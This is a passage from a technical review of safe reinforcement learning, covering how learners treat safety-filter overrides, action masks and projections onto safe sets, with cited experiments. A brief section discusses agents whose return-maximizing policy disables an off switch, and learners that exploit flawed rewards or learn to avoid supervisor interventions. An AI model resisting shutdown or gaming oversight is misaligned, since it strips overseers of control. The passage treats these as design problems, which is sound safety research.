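Recent PPO papers handle overridden steps in different ways. *FAITH* updates the probability of the proposed action using the return that follows the filter's correction. This treats the filter as part of the environment, so the policy can adapt to interventions.

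Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, remove overridden steps from the main part of the actor's update because, they argue, the reward on such a step does not result from the action the actor proposed. Overridden proposals therefore receive no credit or blame, but earlier proposals can still receive it for what happens during the override, because the critic learns from the whole executed flight. This resembles empirical policy value, which also counts later overrides but not the current one, although Conrad and colleagues do not prove that their learner converges to that objective.

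Conrad and colleagues also found an effect that Langlois and Everitt's theory does not cover, because the theory assumes that the learner sees the full state. They trained PPO with a recurrent memory to fly a simulated aircraft through traffic it could only partly observe. They ran each test twice from the same random seed, once with a temporary override and once without. In 23% of pairs, the standard agent failed after an override but succeeded without one. The rate was 7% to 14% for agents that received a signal marking the override and had networks designed to use it.

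To separate the effect of memory from the effect of the aircraft's changed position, the team copied an interrupted agent's memory into an uninterrupted flight. The collision rate rose by 4.6%, although the aircraft's position and current observations were the same. An override can therefore impair performance after it ends, and the size of the effect depends on the learner's network. The study does not show whether removing overridden steps from the actor's update helps, because the standard agent's training also left them out.

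Off-policy actor-critic learners have a related problem. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that when a filter switches to a fixed fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the actor. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) warns that a critic may overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter corrected their consequences. It instead trains the policy to imitate the executed safe actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. This suits its aim of producing a policy that can later run without the filter, when overvaluing an unsafe proposal would be dangerous.

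### When a lower return is acceptable

*Discovering Agents* (2022), which restates the modified-action model in causal terms, notes that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal, so a learner that does not adapt to overrides will often earn less. But the policy with the highest return may be one that disables an off switch, and in Off-Switch the designers wanted the agent to accept a lower expected return instead. Langlois and Everitt also say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable when the reward is flawed, because their repeated attempts to exploit the flaw make it obvious to a supervisor.

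This insensitivity is useful if people intervene only during training, as with a car on a test track, because the policy should not come to rely on their help or avoid places where they stepped in. If the danger remains after training, the override must remain too, because a policy insensitive to overrides will continue to propose dangerous actions.

Training a learner to avoid interventions can also go wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander that a supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A learner with no signal except these interventions avoided them by staying away from the ground, and so never landed. The paper's remedy is to keep the new policy close to an earlier one that already contains some information about the task. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* also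 learn to avoid needless overrides, but while training on the task itself.

Comparing returns alone would miss these differences. In the corridor example, it would rank Q-learning last without showing that the other learners did better by adapting to the supervisor. In Off-Switch, it would favor the agent that disables the supervisor's control.

### Why the Q-learning proof does not cover a hard shield

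Both convergence proofs for Q-learning require the robot to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Occasionally choosing a random action does not guarantee this, because the supervisor may override the random action.

Orseau and Armstrong solve the problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, after n visits to a state, the exploration rate is c/√n and the probability that an interruption fails is c′/√n, for constants c and c′. If m actions are available, the robot executes each one with probability at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot tries every action infinitely often, even though interruptions become almost certain to succeed. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several learners, also requires that interruptions sometimes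 fail.

Occasional failures may be tolerable for a robot that gets wet in the rain, but not for a drone that would hit a building. A hard shield blocks every unsafe action, so the learner never observes the rewards those actions would have produced, and the proof does not apply. If the supervisor in the corridor example stopped every attempt to drive fast, a Q-learner that records executed actions would never update its estimate for driving fast. Its final policy could then depend on that estimate's arbitrary initial value, unless a mask excluded the action from the maximum.

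## Masking forbidden actions in policy-gradient and Q-learning methods

With an action mask, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, so there is no need to choose which one to record. But an engineer has to apply the mask in every calculation that uses the learner's action probabilities or values. Those calculations differ between policy-gradient methods and Q-learning, so an engineer can make different mistakes with each.

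### The mask in a policy-gradient learner

For discrete actions, a policy network gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits l into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax, so the action's probability is practically zero.

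The mask also changes the update. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions whose logits all start at 1. When the learner chooses a₀ and receives a return of 1, REINFORCE changes each logit in proportion to the gradient of log π(a₀ | s) with respect to that logit. This gradient is 1 − π(a₀ | s) for the chosen action and −π(aᵢ | s) for each of the others.

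| | a₀ (chosen) | a₁ | a₂ (forbidden) | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the original logit of a₂ has no effect on the probabilities, so its gradient is zero.

The policy gradient theorem guarantees that such updates point toward higher expected return if the action probabilities are differentiable with respect to the policy's parameters. Huang and Ontañón prove that masked probabilities meet this condition, because in any state the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked update is therefore a valid policy gradient for the masked policy.

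An implementation can also apply the mask when sampling an action but not when computing the update, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. In the example, the learner would choose a₀ with probability 0.33 but compute the gradient as if that probability were 0.25. It would therefore compute the gradient for a different policy from the one that generated the data.

Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the difference between the two updates:

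masked update − naive update = (A / I) Σ ∇π(a | s), summed over the forbidden actions

Here A is the advantage, or how much better the chosen action did than the policy's average in that state. I is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to allowed actions, which is 0.75 in the example. Naive masking therefore lowers the probability of forbidden actions after a better-than-average result and raises it after a worse one. Hou and colleagues conclude that naive masking is valid and trains the masked and unmasked policies together. However, exact advantages average zero over the masked policy's choices, so the extra changes to the probability of forbidden actions would cancel out. In practice, advantage estimates contain errors and PPO makes several updates from each batch of data, so the two methods can still behave differently.

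### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point each time a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. Each action included choosing the square of the unit to command. Usually only two squares held a unit the agent could use, so a random choice of square was valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest.

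Each version of PPO trained for 500,000 steps with each of four random seeds. The mask limited the choice of unit and attack target to valid squares. Agents without a mask received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table shows the time to first reward as a share of training, with the range across the four penalties for the unmasked agents.

| Map | First reward, masked | First reward, penalized | Final return, masked | Final return, best penalty | Return after removing mask |
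|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.07% | 0.51–0.60% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.05% | 1.57–3.43% | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 0.08% | 0.40–0.44% | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.07% | 1.40–1.92% | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The game discards invalid commands, so masking them does not lower the best achievable return. The difference between masked and penalized agents therefore comes entirely from how far their learned policies fall short of that best return. On the largest map, agents with a penalty of 0 chose an invalid unit on almost all of the 200 steps in an episode. Agents with a penalty of 0.01 stopped doing this but still harvested almost nothing.

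Naive masking did better than its theory might suggest. Its final return was 38.5 on the largest map and at least 40 on the others. On the smallest map it reached 59.6 because the agents also harvested resources on the far side, so the correctly masked agents must also have fallen short there. But on the largest map, naive masking took 49% of training to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for correct masking, and its policy changed much more between updates.

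The benefit of a mask also depends on how much of the action it covers. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) notes that masks in some StarCraft II experiments restricted the type of action but not its details, such as its target, and suggests that this could explain why masking made less difference there.

### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

Unmasked training can fail even when invalid actions do no harm. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corridor that leads to a staircase. Descending does nothing in the corridor, so updates there lower its probability. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, the probability of descending also falls at the staircase, before the agent has reached it.

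The authors prove an upper bound for a simplified network with fixed features and n actions that start out equally likely:

π(descend | staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n

K is the total suppression that carries over from the states the agent has visited. It grows with each update if "descend" is worse than some valid action in those states and the network represents them and the staircase similarly. A mask prevents this suppression because an invalid action's logit receives no gradient.

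In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of unmasked training. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, which kept the agent from reaching deeper floors. The agents eventually recovered much of the lost performance, so masking improved the final return by only 1.6 to 3.5 points, depending on the network. The experiments used only PPO, so they do not show whether DQN has a similar problem.

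### Agents that lose their mask

An agent may have to work without its mask after training, for example if a simulator can identify invalid actions but a physical robot can't. Correct masking does not directly train the logits of forbidden actions. Their final values are side effects of updates to other actions, so the results of removing the mask vary.

Huang and Ontañón's agents kept 43% to 84% of their return when they lost the mask. Hou and colleagues used the same maps but trained for a million steps, and their correctly masked agents earned almost nothing without the mask except on the smallest map.

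Hou and colleagues also tested whether changing PPO's update would help. PPO weights each advantage by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. All versions used the mask for sampling but differed in which probabilities entered this ratio.

| Version | New probability | Old probability | Return with mask | Return after removing mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy masking | masked | masked | about 34 | almost none on the three larger maps |
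| Naive masking | unmasked | unmasked | almost 40 | about 30 |
| Off-policy masking | unmasked | masked | almost 40 | highest of the three |

On-policy masking reached a return of 40 first, after 3% to 7% of training, but then became unstable. Off-policy masking performed best without the mask because it trains the unmasked policy directly and uses the masked policy to collect data. Its ratio, which starts at 0.25/0.33, or about 0.75, in the four-action example, corrects for the difference between the two policies. All three versions use PPO, so "off-policy" here does not mean DQN or SAC. The experiment isolates the effect of the update because the mask, task and sampling method stay the same.

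Zabounidis and colleagues found a more complete collapse in Craftax. Their mask also blocks fatal actions, such as walking into lava. They trained PPO with three kinds of network and tried adding a component that learns to predict which actions are valid. After training, this predictor can replace the true mask.

| Network | Trained and run without mask | Trained and run with mask | Trained with mask, then lost it | Trained with mask and predictor, run with predicted mask |
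|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Recurrent with transformer | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

Agents trained with a mask score higher in all three rows if the mask is still available after training. If it isn't, they score far below agents that never had one. The predictor recovers most of the loss, though for two of the three networks the result is slightly worse than with unmasked training. The predictor also needs correct validity labels during training.

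### Three places for the mask in Q-learning

A Q-learner can choose a forbidden action when it explores at random or when it picks the action with the highest value. The mask must therefore restrict both choices. It must also restrict the maximum in the update target:

target = r + γ max over a′ in A_safe(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

If the engineer forgets either of the first two, the agent will visibly take forbidden actions. An error in the target is harder to notice because the agent still behaves safely. The target also requires the safe action set for the next state, which the program must either store with each step or recompute when it trains on that step later.

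Suppose the blocked action in the next state still has its untrained initial value of 5, while the best allowed action is worth 1. With a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the correct target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the target is computed without the mask, it is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The learner would normally correct the overestimate by trying the action, but it can never try a blocked action, so every update repeats the error.

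The inflated value can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a second route leads to a state worth 2, so its correct value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The learner chooses the first route because 4.5 is greater than 1.8, but receives only 0.9. If the blocked action's value had started at 0, the maximum would have been 1 and the missing mask would have made no difference. Two programs with the same mistake can therefore show very different performance losses because of their initial values. In a neural network, the blocked action's value can also drift as the network trains on other actions.

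Double DQN, a standard remedy for overestimation, is unlikely to solve this problem. The method, which *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes as a partial correction, selects the next action with one network and evaluates it with another. Neither network has data on the blocked action, so both may overvalue it. Sarsa avoids the problem because its target uses a next action chosen under the mask.

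The same error can occur when the blocked action's value is accurate. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one path leads to a choice between an unsafe route with a return of 3 and a safe one with a return of 1. Another path is safe throughout and has a return of 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the first path at 3, so the agent takes it. If the mask applies only to action choices, the agent must then take the safe route and gets a return of 1. If the mask also applies to the target, the first path is valued at 1, so the agent takes the second path and gets 2.

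Kalweit and colleagues also compared the two versions of DQN in a driving simulator, where the agent decided when to change lanes. It had to avoid collisions, keep right and limit its lane changes. Both versions learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps, so differences in exploration could not affect the result. In ten training runs, the version without a mask in the target never changed lanes, while the version with the mask drove fast and satisfied all the constraints.

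Masking in all three places also restores a convergence guarantee for Q-learning. The proofs for safely interruptible agents required the agent to try every action, including unsafe ones. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush et al., 2018) proves convergence to the optimal values of the allowed actions as long as the agent keeps trying those actions in every state. If the agent has to learn the mask, the result still holds with high probability under assumptions about how the mask depends on the state.

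They applied this method to DQN in the text game Zork, using feedback such as "you cannot take that" to learn which actions to block. In a quest with 215 possible actions, the masked agent clearly outperformed ordinary DQN and did about as well as an agent given only 35 relevant actions from the start. Because the experiment added the mask in all three places at once, it does not show how much each contributed.

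The principle also applies to masks on rewards. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained a DQN agent to play a bluffing card game and used a mask to remove or penalize the reward for lying. They use the masked values to choose the next action in the update target, so the value estimates account for how the agent will behave later.

### Masks for continuous actions

For a continuous action such as motor torque, a mask has to restrict a range of values. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces three such masks for PPO. One, the ray mask, compresses the full range of actions into the allowed range. If torque can range from −1 to 1 but only values from 0 to 0.6 are safe, the mask converts 0.8 to about 0.51 and 0.9 to about 0.56. Different actions remain different after masking, and PPO can use the original action's probability in its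 gradient without error.

The distributional mask is closer to the discrete version. It removes the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the allowed set and rescales the rest. The correct gradient is

∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log P(s)

where P(s) is the probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues left out the second term because they could not compute it efficiently for the shapes of their allowed sets. The result is the continuous form of naive masking, since the mask affects sampling but not the gradient.

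Simpler allowed sets make exact calculations possible. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) covers Gaussian policies in which each action dimension is independent and has its own allowed interval. The truncated policy then splits into one-dimensional distributions, and its entropy, a measure of randomness, has an exact formula. The formula is useful for SAC, whose objective rewards entropy, and for PPO, which often includes a smaller entropy bonus.

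Stolz and colleagues tested their three masks on four control tasks. PPO learned faster and reached a higher final reward with each mask than without one, so even the approximate gradient was good enough to help. They tuned each mask separately for each task and did not test other learning algorithms.

TD3's policy is deterministic, so it has no action probabilities to rescale. *CAMEL* (2025) instead maps the actor's output to a range around an action suggested by a program that a language model wrote. Training applies this restriction only some of the time, so the agent also learns to act without it and depends less on the suggestions, which may be poor.

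### How much of the difference is inherent

Masking does not have to make learning harder. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) note that if the mask is known, learning the rest of the task is statistically the same as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They criticize penalizing forbidden actions instead, because penalties mix something known for certain, that an action is forbidden, with noisy information about reward. Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning both have valid masked updates. In the example by Kalweit and colleagues, the drop from 2 to 1 disappears when the mask is also applied to the Q-learning target.

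Some differences between learners remain. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) argues that masked policy-gradient methods have stronger convergence guarantees because their policies change smoothly, while a small change in an action value can abruptly switch which action a Q-learner chooses. But this difference exists with or without a mask, so it doesn't by itself explain why a mask would reduce one learner's performance more than another's. The effect of a mask can also vary with the network used in a single algorithm. In Craftax, the mask added 3.5 points for PPO with a feedforward network but only 1.6 with a recurrent one.

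None of these experiments compares correctly masked PPO and DQN on the same task, so they do not provide a percentage for the inherent part. Stolz and colleagues mention that an extension of Huang and Ontañón's work to off-policy learning had similar results, which suggests that the benefits of masking are not specific to PPO. The clearest failures in Q-learning came from leaving the mask out of the target, and the clearest failures in PPO came from training without a mask or removing it after training. Until a comparison rules out these causes, a larger loss for one learner is weak evidence that the algorithm itself is less suited to masking. A control benchmark with five learners, covered below, comes closer to such a comparison.

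## Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one

Masks for continuous actions usually require extra information about the safe action set, such as its center. Action projection needs only the safety constraints themselves. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the projection executes

Φ(s, a) = the action ã in A_safe(s) that minimizes ‖ã − a‖²

The nearest safe action may not be the best one, because similar actions can have very different values. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) worked out when a learner can still reach the best safe policy if each unsafe action is replaced with the nearest safe one. The conditions differ between Q-learning and policy-gradient methods.

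### Why projection fails in Q-learning

Suppose a robot has to cross a road at a speed a between 0 and 10. It can wait for a gap in traffic or hurry across ahead of the cars, and its action values are

Q(s, a) = max{8 − (a − 2)², 10 − (a − 9)²}

Only speeds up to 6 are safe.

| Rule | Speed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Best action without the constraint | 9 | 10 |
| Best action without the constraint, then projected | 6 | 1 |
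| Best action within the safe set | 2 | 8 |

The constraint gap is 2, but projection loses 9, so the other 7 points are a learner shortfall.

Gros and colleagues prove that choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value is optimal if the estimates are correct for all safe actions. Projecting the best unrestricted action onto the safe set is generally not optimal. The learner's estimates for unsafe actions may also be wrong, because it never executes them. They therefore recommend searching for the highest value only within the safe set, both when acting and in the update target, as a correctly masked Q-learner does.

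The result is compatible with the proof that a perfect filter preserves the best safe return, because that proof applies to a learner that estimates the value of the actions it proposes. Such a learner would find that proposing 9 is worth 1 and would choose 2.

With one action dimension, projection fails only if the values have more than one peak or the safe set has a gap. With two dimensions, a single peak is enough. Suppose a robot sets its left wheel speed x and right wheel speed y, with values

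Q = 10 − (x − 2)² − 4(x − y)²

The best action is (2, 2), worth 10. If a safety limit requires x ≤ 1, projection slows only the left wheel, so the robot executes (1, 2) and veers off course. That action is worth 5. The best safe action, worth 9, slows both wheels to (1, 1).

### Correcting a deterministic policy gradient

A policy-gradient learner can avoid this loss by learning to propose (2, 1), which the projection replaces with (1, 1) before execution. It can learn this only if its update accounts for the projection.

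Without a constraint, the update for a deterministic policy multiplies the effect of the parameters on the action by the effect of the action on its value:

∇J = E[∇π(s) ∇Q(s, a)]

Here J is the expected return, and the second gradient is taken with respect to the action. Gros and colleagues add a matrix M between the two terms to describe how the executed action responds to a change in the proposal:

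∇J = E[∇π(s) M(s) ∇Q(s, ã)]

To derive M, suppose the proposal changes by a small amount da. If a constraint is active, meaning that the executed action lies on its boundary, that action can slide along the boundary but cannot cross it. Its change is therefore

dã = N n

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary and n is the distance moved in each of those directions. The executed action must also remain the closest safe one to the proposal, which gives

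NᵀHN n = Nᵀ da

H is the identity matrix plus a term for the curvature of the boundary. Solving for n and substituting gives dã = M da, with

M = N (NᵀHN)⁻¹ Nᵀ

If the boundary is flat, this simplifies to M = NNᵀ, which removes the part of the gradient that points across the boundary and leaves the rest unchanged. A curved boundary also rescales the part that runs along it. For example, if the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposed action is 2 from its center, a small sideways change in the proposal moves the executed action half as far. When no constraint is active, M is the identity matrix and the update is unchanged. M is zero if the active constraints block every direction, and the policy then learns nothing from that state.

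Omitting M can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose one parameter θ sets both wheel speeds and currently equals 2, so the robot proposes (2, 2) and executes (1, 2). The slope of Q at the executed action is 10 for the left wheel and −8 for the right. The uncorrected gradient for θ is 10 − 8 = 2, so the learner increases θ. But the left wheel cannot go faster, so increasing θ speeds up only the right wheel and makes the robot veer more. Including M removes the 10 and leaves a gradient of −8, so the learner reduces θ.

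An experiment with robot arms measured the effect of a similar error. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, trained TD3 to control a simulated two-jointed arm, with ten runs per version. Without an added constraint, it earned 17.6. They then limited the combined torque and connected the projection to the learner in three ways:

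- The critic learned from executed actions, while the actor ignored the projection and followed the critic's slope at its own proposal. It earned −4.7.
- The actor's gradient accounted for the projection. It earned 19.1.
- Both actor and critic used proposed actions, as if the projection were part of the environment. It earned 17.8.

The constraint thus lowered measured performance by 22.2 points with the first connection and raised it slightly with the other two. The learner, task and safe set were the same, so the connection caused the loss. Under a loose limit on the joints' combined power, all three versions earned between 16.5 and 17.6.

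### The critic for a stochastic policy

A stochastic policy needs a different correction because projection concentrates probability on the boundary. Suppose a policy draws a throttle setting from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and the safety limit is 0.6. About 31% of the draws exceed the limit, and projection changes them all to exactly 0.6. The distribution of executed actions has no ordinary probability density at 0.6, so the learner cannot use the executed action's log probability in the update.

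Gros and colleagues prove that the correct gradient is

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) A(s, ã)]

The probability term uses the original policy and the proposed action a. The advantage A must come from a critic that evaluates the projected policy at the executed action ã. If the policy proposes 0.9, the gradient of its log probability with respect to the mean is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.2² = 10. Incorrectly using the executed action, 0.6, would give 2.5.

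The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different actions. The executed actions then have an ordinary density, equal to the density of the proposals times a factor for how much the approximation stretches or compresses the action space. That factor does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient. The formula follows as the approximation approaches the exact projection.

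Gros and colleagues expect the return lost by the uncorrected methods to depend on the task, but they did not measure it. Their only simulation illustrates the stochastic method and does not include an uncorrected learner for comparison.

### Two places for the projection

Markgraf and colleagues compared two designs that execute the same action for any given proposal:

- In the safe-environment design, the projection is part of the environment. The critic learns the value of proposed actions.
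- In the safe-policy design, the projection is the last layer of the policy. The critic learns the value of executed actions, and the actor's gradient passes through the projection, as in the corrected deterministic formula.

The best attainable return is the same in both, and for some stochastic learners the training is identical too. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for instance, estimates the advantage from quantities such as

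r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the estimated value of a state. Neither the proposed nor the executed action appears in this expression, and the probability term uses the proposed action in both designs. If both start with the same parameters and use the same settings, every update is therefore the same.

Deterministic learners such as TD3 use a critic that takes the action as an input, so the two designs give them different gradients.

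### Action aliasing

Action aliasing occurs when different proposed actions are replaced by the same executed action. With a throttle limit of 0.6, for example, proposals of 0.7 and 0.9 are both executed as 0.6. With several action dimensions, all unsafe proposals along a line perpendicular to a flat boundary map to the same point on that boundary. At a corner of the safe set, a whole region of unsafe proposals maps to the corner point.

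Suppose the best throttle setting is 0.3 and the action values are

Q = 10 − 100(a − 0.3)²

The policy proposes 0.9, but the projection executes 0.6 instead, which is worth 1. The policy should reduce its proposal, but neither design provides an exact gradient for doing so.

In the safe-environment design, a perfect critic assigns a value of 1 to every proposal above 0.6, so its slope at 0.9 is zero. Markgraf and colleagues call this problem a flat-lining critic.

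In the safe-policy design, the critic's slope at the executed action is −60, which correctly points to a lower setting. But changing the proposal from 0.9 to 0.89 still executes 0.6, so the projection's slope is zero, and so is its product with the critic's slope. When actions have several dimensions, the projection's slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian. This matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that changing the proposal in at least one direction doesn't affect the executed action. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) identified this problem in action-constrained learning and noted that it can be especially severe early in training, when proposals are often far from the safe set.

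Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing does more harm in the safe-policy design, where the projection itself removes directions from the Jacobian, however accurate the critic is. In the other design, the neural-network critic's errors may leave some slope where the true values are flat.

### Moving the projection changes the cost

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running an energy system to keep a building comfortable at low cost. They trained TD3 seven times per version and tested each run with ten random seeds. They tried each remedy, explained below, with four weights. The table shows average returns, with only the best result for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

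| Task | Safe environment | Safe policy | Safe environment, reward penalty | Safe policy, distance loss | Safe policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy system | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

The paper reports no returns without the projection, so the performance loss from each design is unknown. But the unconstrained return would be the same for both, so the difference between their returns equals the difference between their performance losses. Without a remedy, moving the projection into the policy increased TD3's performance loss by about 17 points on the quadrotor, 17 on navigation and 10 on the energy system. The safe set and the best attainable return did not change, so the whole increase is learner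 shortfall. The 1-point difference on the pendulum is small compared with the standard deviation of about 7 in each result.

A2C performed the same whether the projection was in the environment or in the policy, as the theory predicts. On the quadrotor, it scored −66.1 in both designs. TD3 scored 17 points higher than A2C with the projection in the environment, but no higher with it in the policy. An experimenter who tested only one design could easily attribute the result to the learners alone.

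### Penalties and other remedies

In the safe-environment design, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalty = w ‖a − ã‖²

When the throttle limit is 0.6 and the weight w is 1, proposals of 0.8 and 0.9 lose 0.04 and 0.09 points, respectively. The critic's values now rise as proposals get closer to the safe set.

A reward penalty cannot fix the safe-policy design, because the gradient still passes through the rank-deficient Jacobian. One alternative adds the same distance directly to the actor's loss. This term doesn't account for later corrections, and its effect fades as the proposed action approaches the boundary of the safe set, so it doesn't move the policy into the interior. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict the total future penalty from the proposed action. This critic's gradient bypasses the projection and can move the policy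 into the interior.

Both safe-policy remedies improved TD3's return on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on balancing and energy, where good actions were often inside the safe set. The distance loss did better on navigation, where the best safe route passes close to the obstacles. On each task, at least one of the two matched or outperformed TD3 with a reward penalty. However, the safe-policy versions took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long to train as the basic safe-environment version. The remedies also had an advantage over the basic designs because their results came from the best of four weights.

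Penalties had mixed effects because they change what the learner optimizes. On the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 improved A2C's return from −177.1 to −24.6 and reduced the average number of interventions from 170 to 0.5. But for TD3 on the same task, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. That policy triggered no interventions in testing, so it incurred no penalties there and must have learned worse behavior. On navigation, a weight of 2 lowered A2C's return from −19.5 to −56.1 and increased interventions from 57 to 100.

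Other methods avoid differentiating the exact projection. Lin and colleagues choose a target action inside the safe set and train the policy to imitate it. In tests by Kasaura and colleagues, this method scored 19.7 on the torque-limited arm, among the best results. But on one running task it scored 6,213, while TD3 with the projection in the environment scored 8,255.

*SAGE* (2026) uses a softened projection during training. Instead of enforcing the limit exactly, it minimizes

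½‖ã − a‖² + (κ/2) × (total squared violation)

With a limit of 0.6 and κ = 9, a proposed action of 0.9 becomes 0.63, and a small change in the proposal has one-tenth of its usual effect instead of none.

*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) replaces projection with a function that, like the ray mask, compresses all proposals into the allowed range. The function's slope is always positive inside the action limits, but it is proportional to 1/(1 + u²)^(3/2), where u is the proposal. At u = 3, the slope is about 3% of its value at zero.

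Keeping the gradient above zero does not guarantee good results with every learner. Kasaura and colleagues also tested a squashing function, which keeps the gradient above zero, under a limit that changed with the arm's position. TD3 scored 17.8 with this function, but SAC scored −2.3, compared with 18.2 for SAC with the projection in the environment. Kasaura and colleagues could not explain SAC's low score.

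### One projection with three learners

In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) report returns with and without the projection, so the performance lost to it can be calculated. They trained PPO, SAC and short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which computes gradients by differentiating through a simulator. The projection was part of the environment for PPO and SAC and part of the policy for SHAC. They ran each version ten times, with settings tuned for training without the projection.

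| Learner | Pendulum without | Pendulum with | Measured cost | Quadrotor without | Quadrotor with | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −596 | −10 | −586 | −1,710 | −402 | −1,308 |
| SAC | −14 | −1,083 | 1,069 | −1,046 | −338 | −708 |
| SHAC | −8 | −8 | 0 | −157 | −333 | 176 |

On the pendulum, the same projection in the same place greatly helped PPO and severely harmed SAC. The size of PPO's gain is uncertain because its results without the projection varied widely. SAC's loss is clearer because SHAC scored −8 under the same constraint, so SAC finished at least 1,075 points below the best safe policy.

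SAC performed almost optimally early in training, but then its critic diverged. Walter and colleagues attribute the divergence to SAC's reliance on the probability of the chosen action. However, SAC with the projection in the environment was among the best methods in most of Kasaura and colleagues' tests, so this is not a general weakness of SAC under projection.

SHAC's pendulum average excludes runs that did not converge, one without the projection and two with it. The pendulum has only one action dimension, so SHAC gets no gradient when it proposes an unsafe action. On the quadrotor, adding a distance loss restored SHAC's performance to about its level without the projection. Most of the 176-point drop in performance there therefore came from the lost gradient rather than from the safety constraint.

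## One shield with five learners in partly hidden gridworlds

Walter and colleagues found that the same projection helped PPO and harmed SAC on a pendulum. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compares five algorithms trained with and without a shield on six small grid tasks with discrete actions. The algorithms are REINFORCE, PPO, DQN, double DQN and a discrete version of SAC.

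In Refuel, a rover must cross the grid before its energy runs out. In Obstacle, an agent looks for the exit of a maze of traps, and in Rocks it collects valuable rocks and leaves dangerous ones. The other three tasks involve moving robots, which the agent must stay away from (Avoid), escape (Evade) or catch (Intercept). The agent observes only part of its situation and earns little or nothing until it reaches a goal.

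### How the shield tracks possible positions

The shield uses a partial model that lists the possible transitions between states but not their probabilities or rewards. It uses this model to track every state the agent could be in. After each action, it finds the states the agent could have reached from those states, then removes any that do not match the new observation.

Suppose a robot could be in cell 2 or 3 of a row, and a move east carries it one or two cells. It could end up in cell 3, 4 or 5. If cell 5 is a trap, the shield blocks the move even if the robot is almost certainly in cell 2, because the rule forbids any chance of entering a trap, however small.

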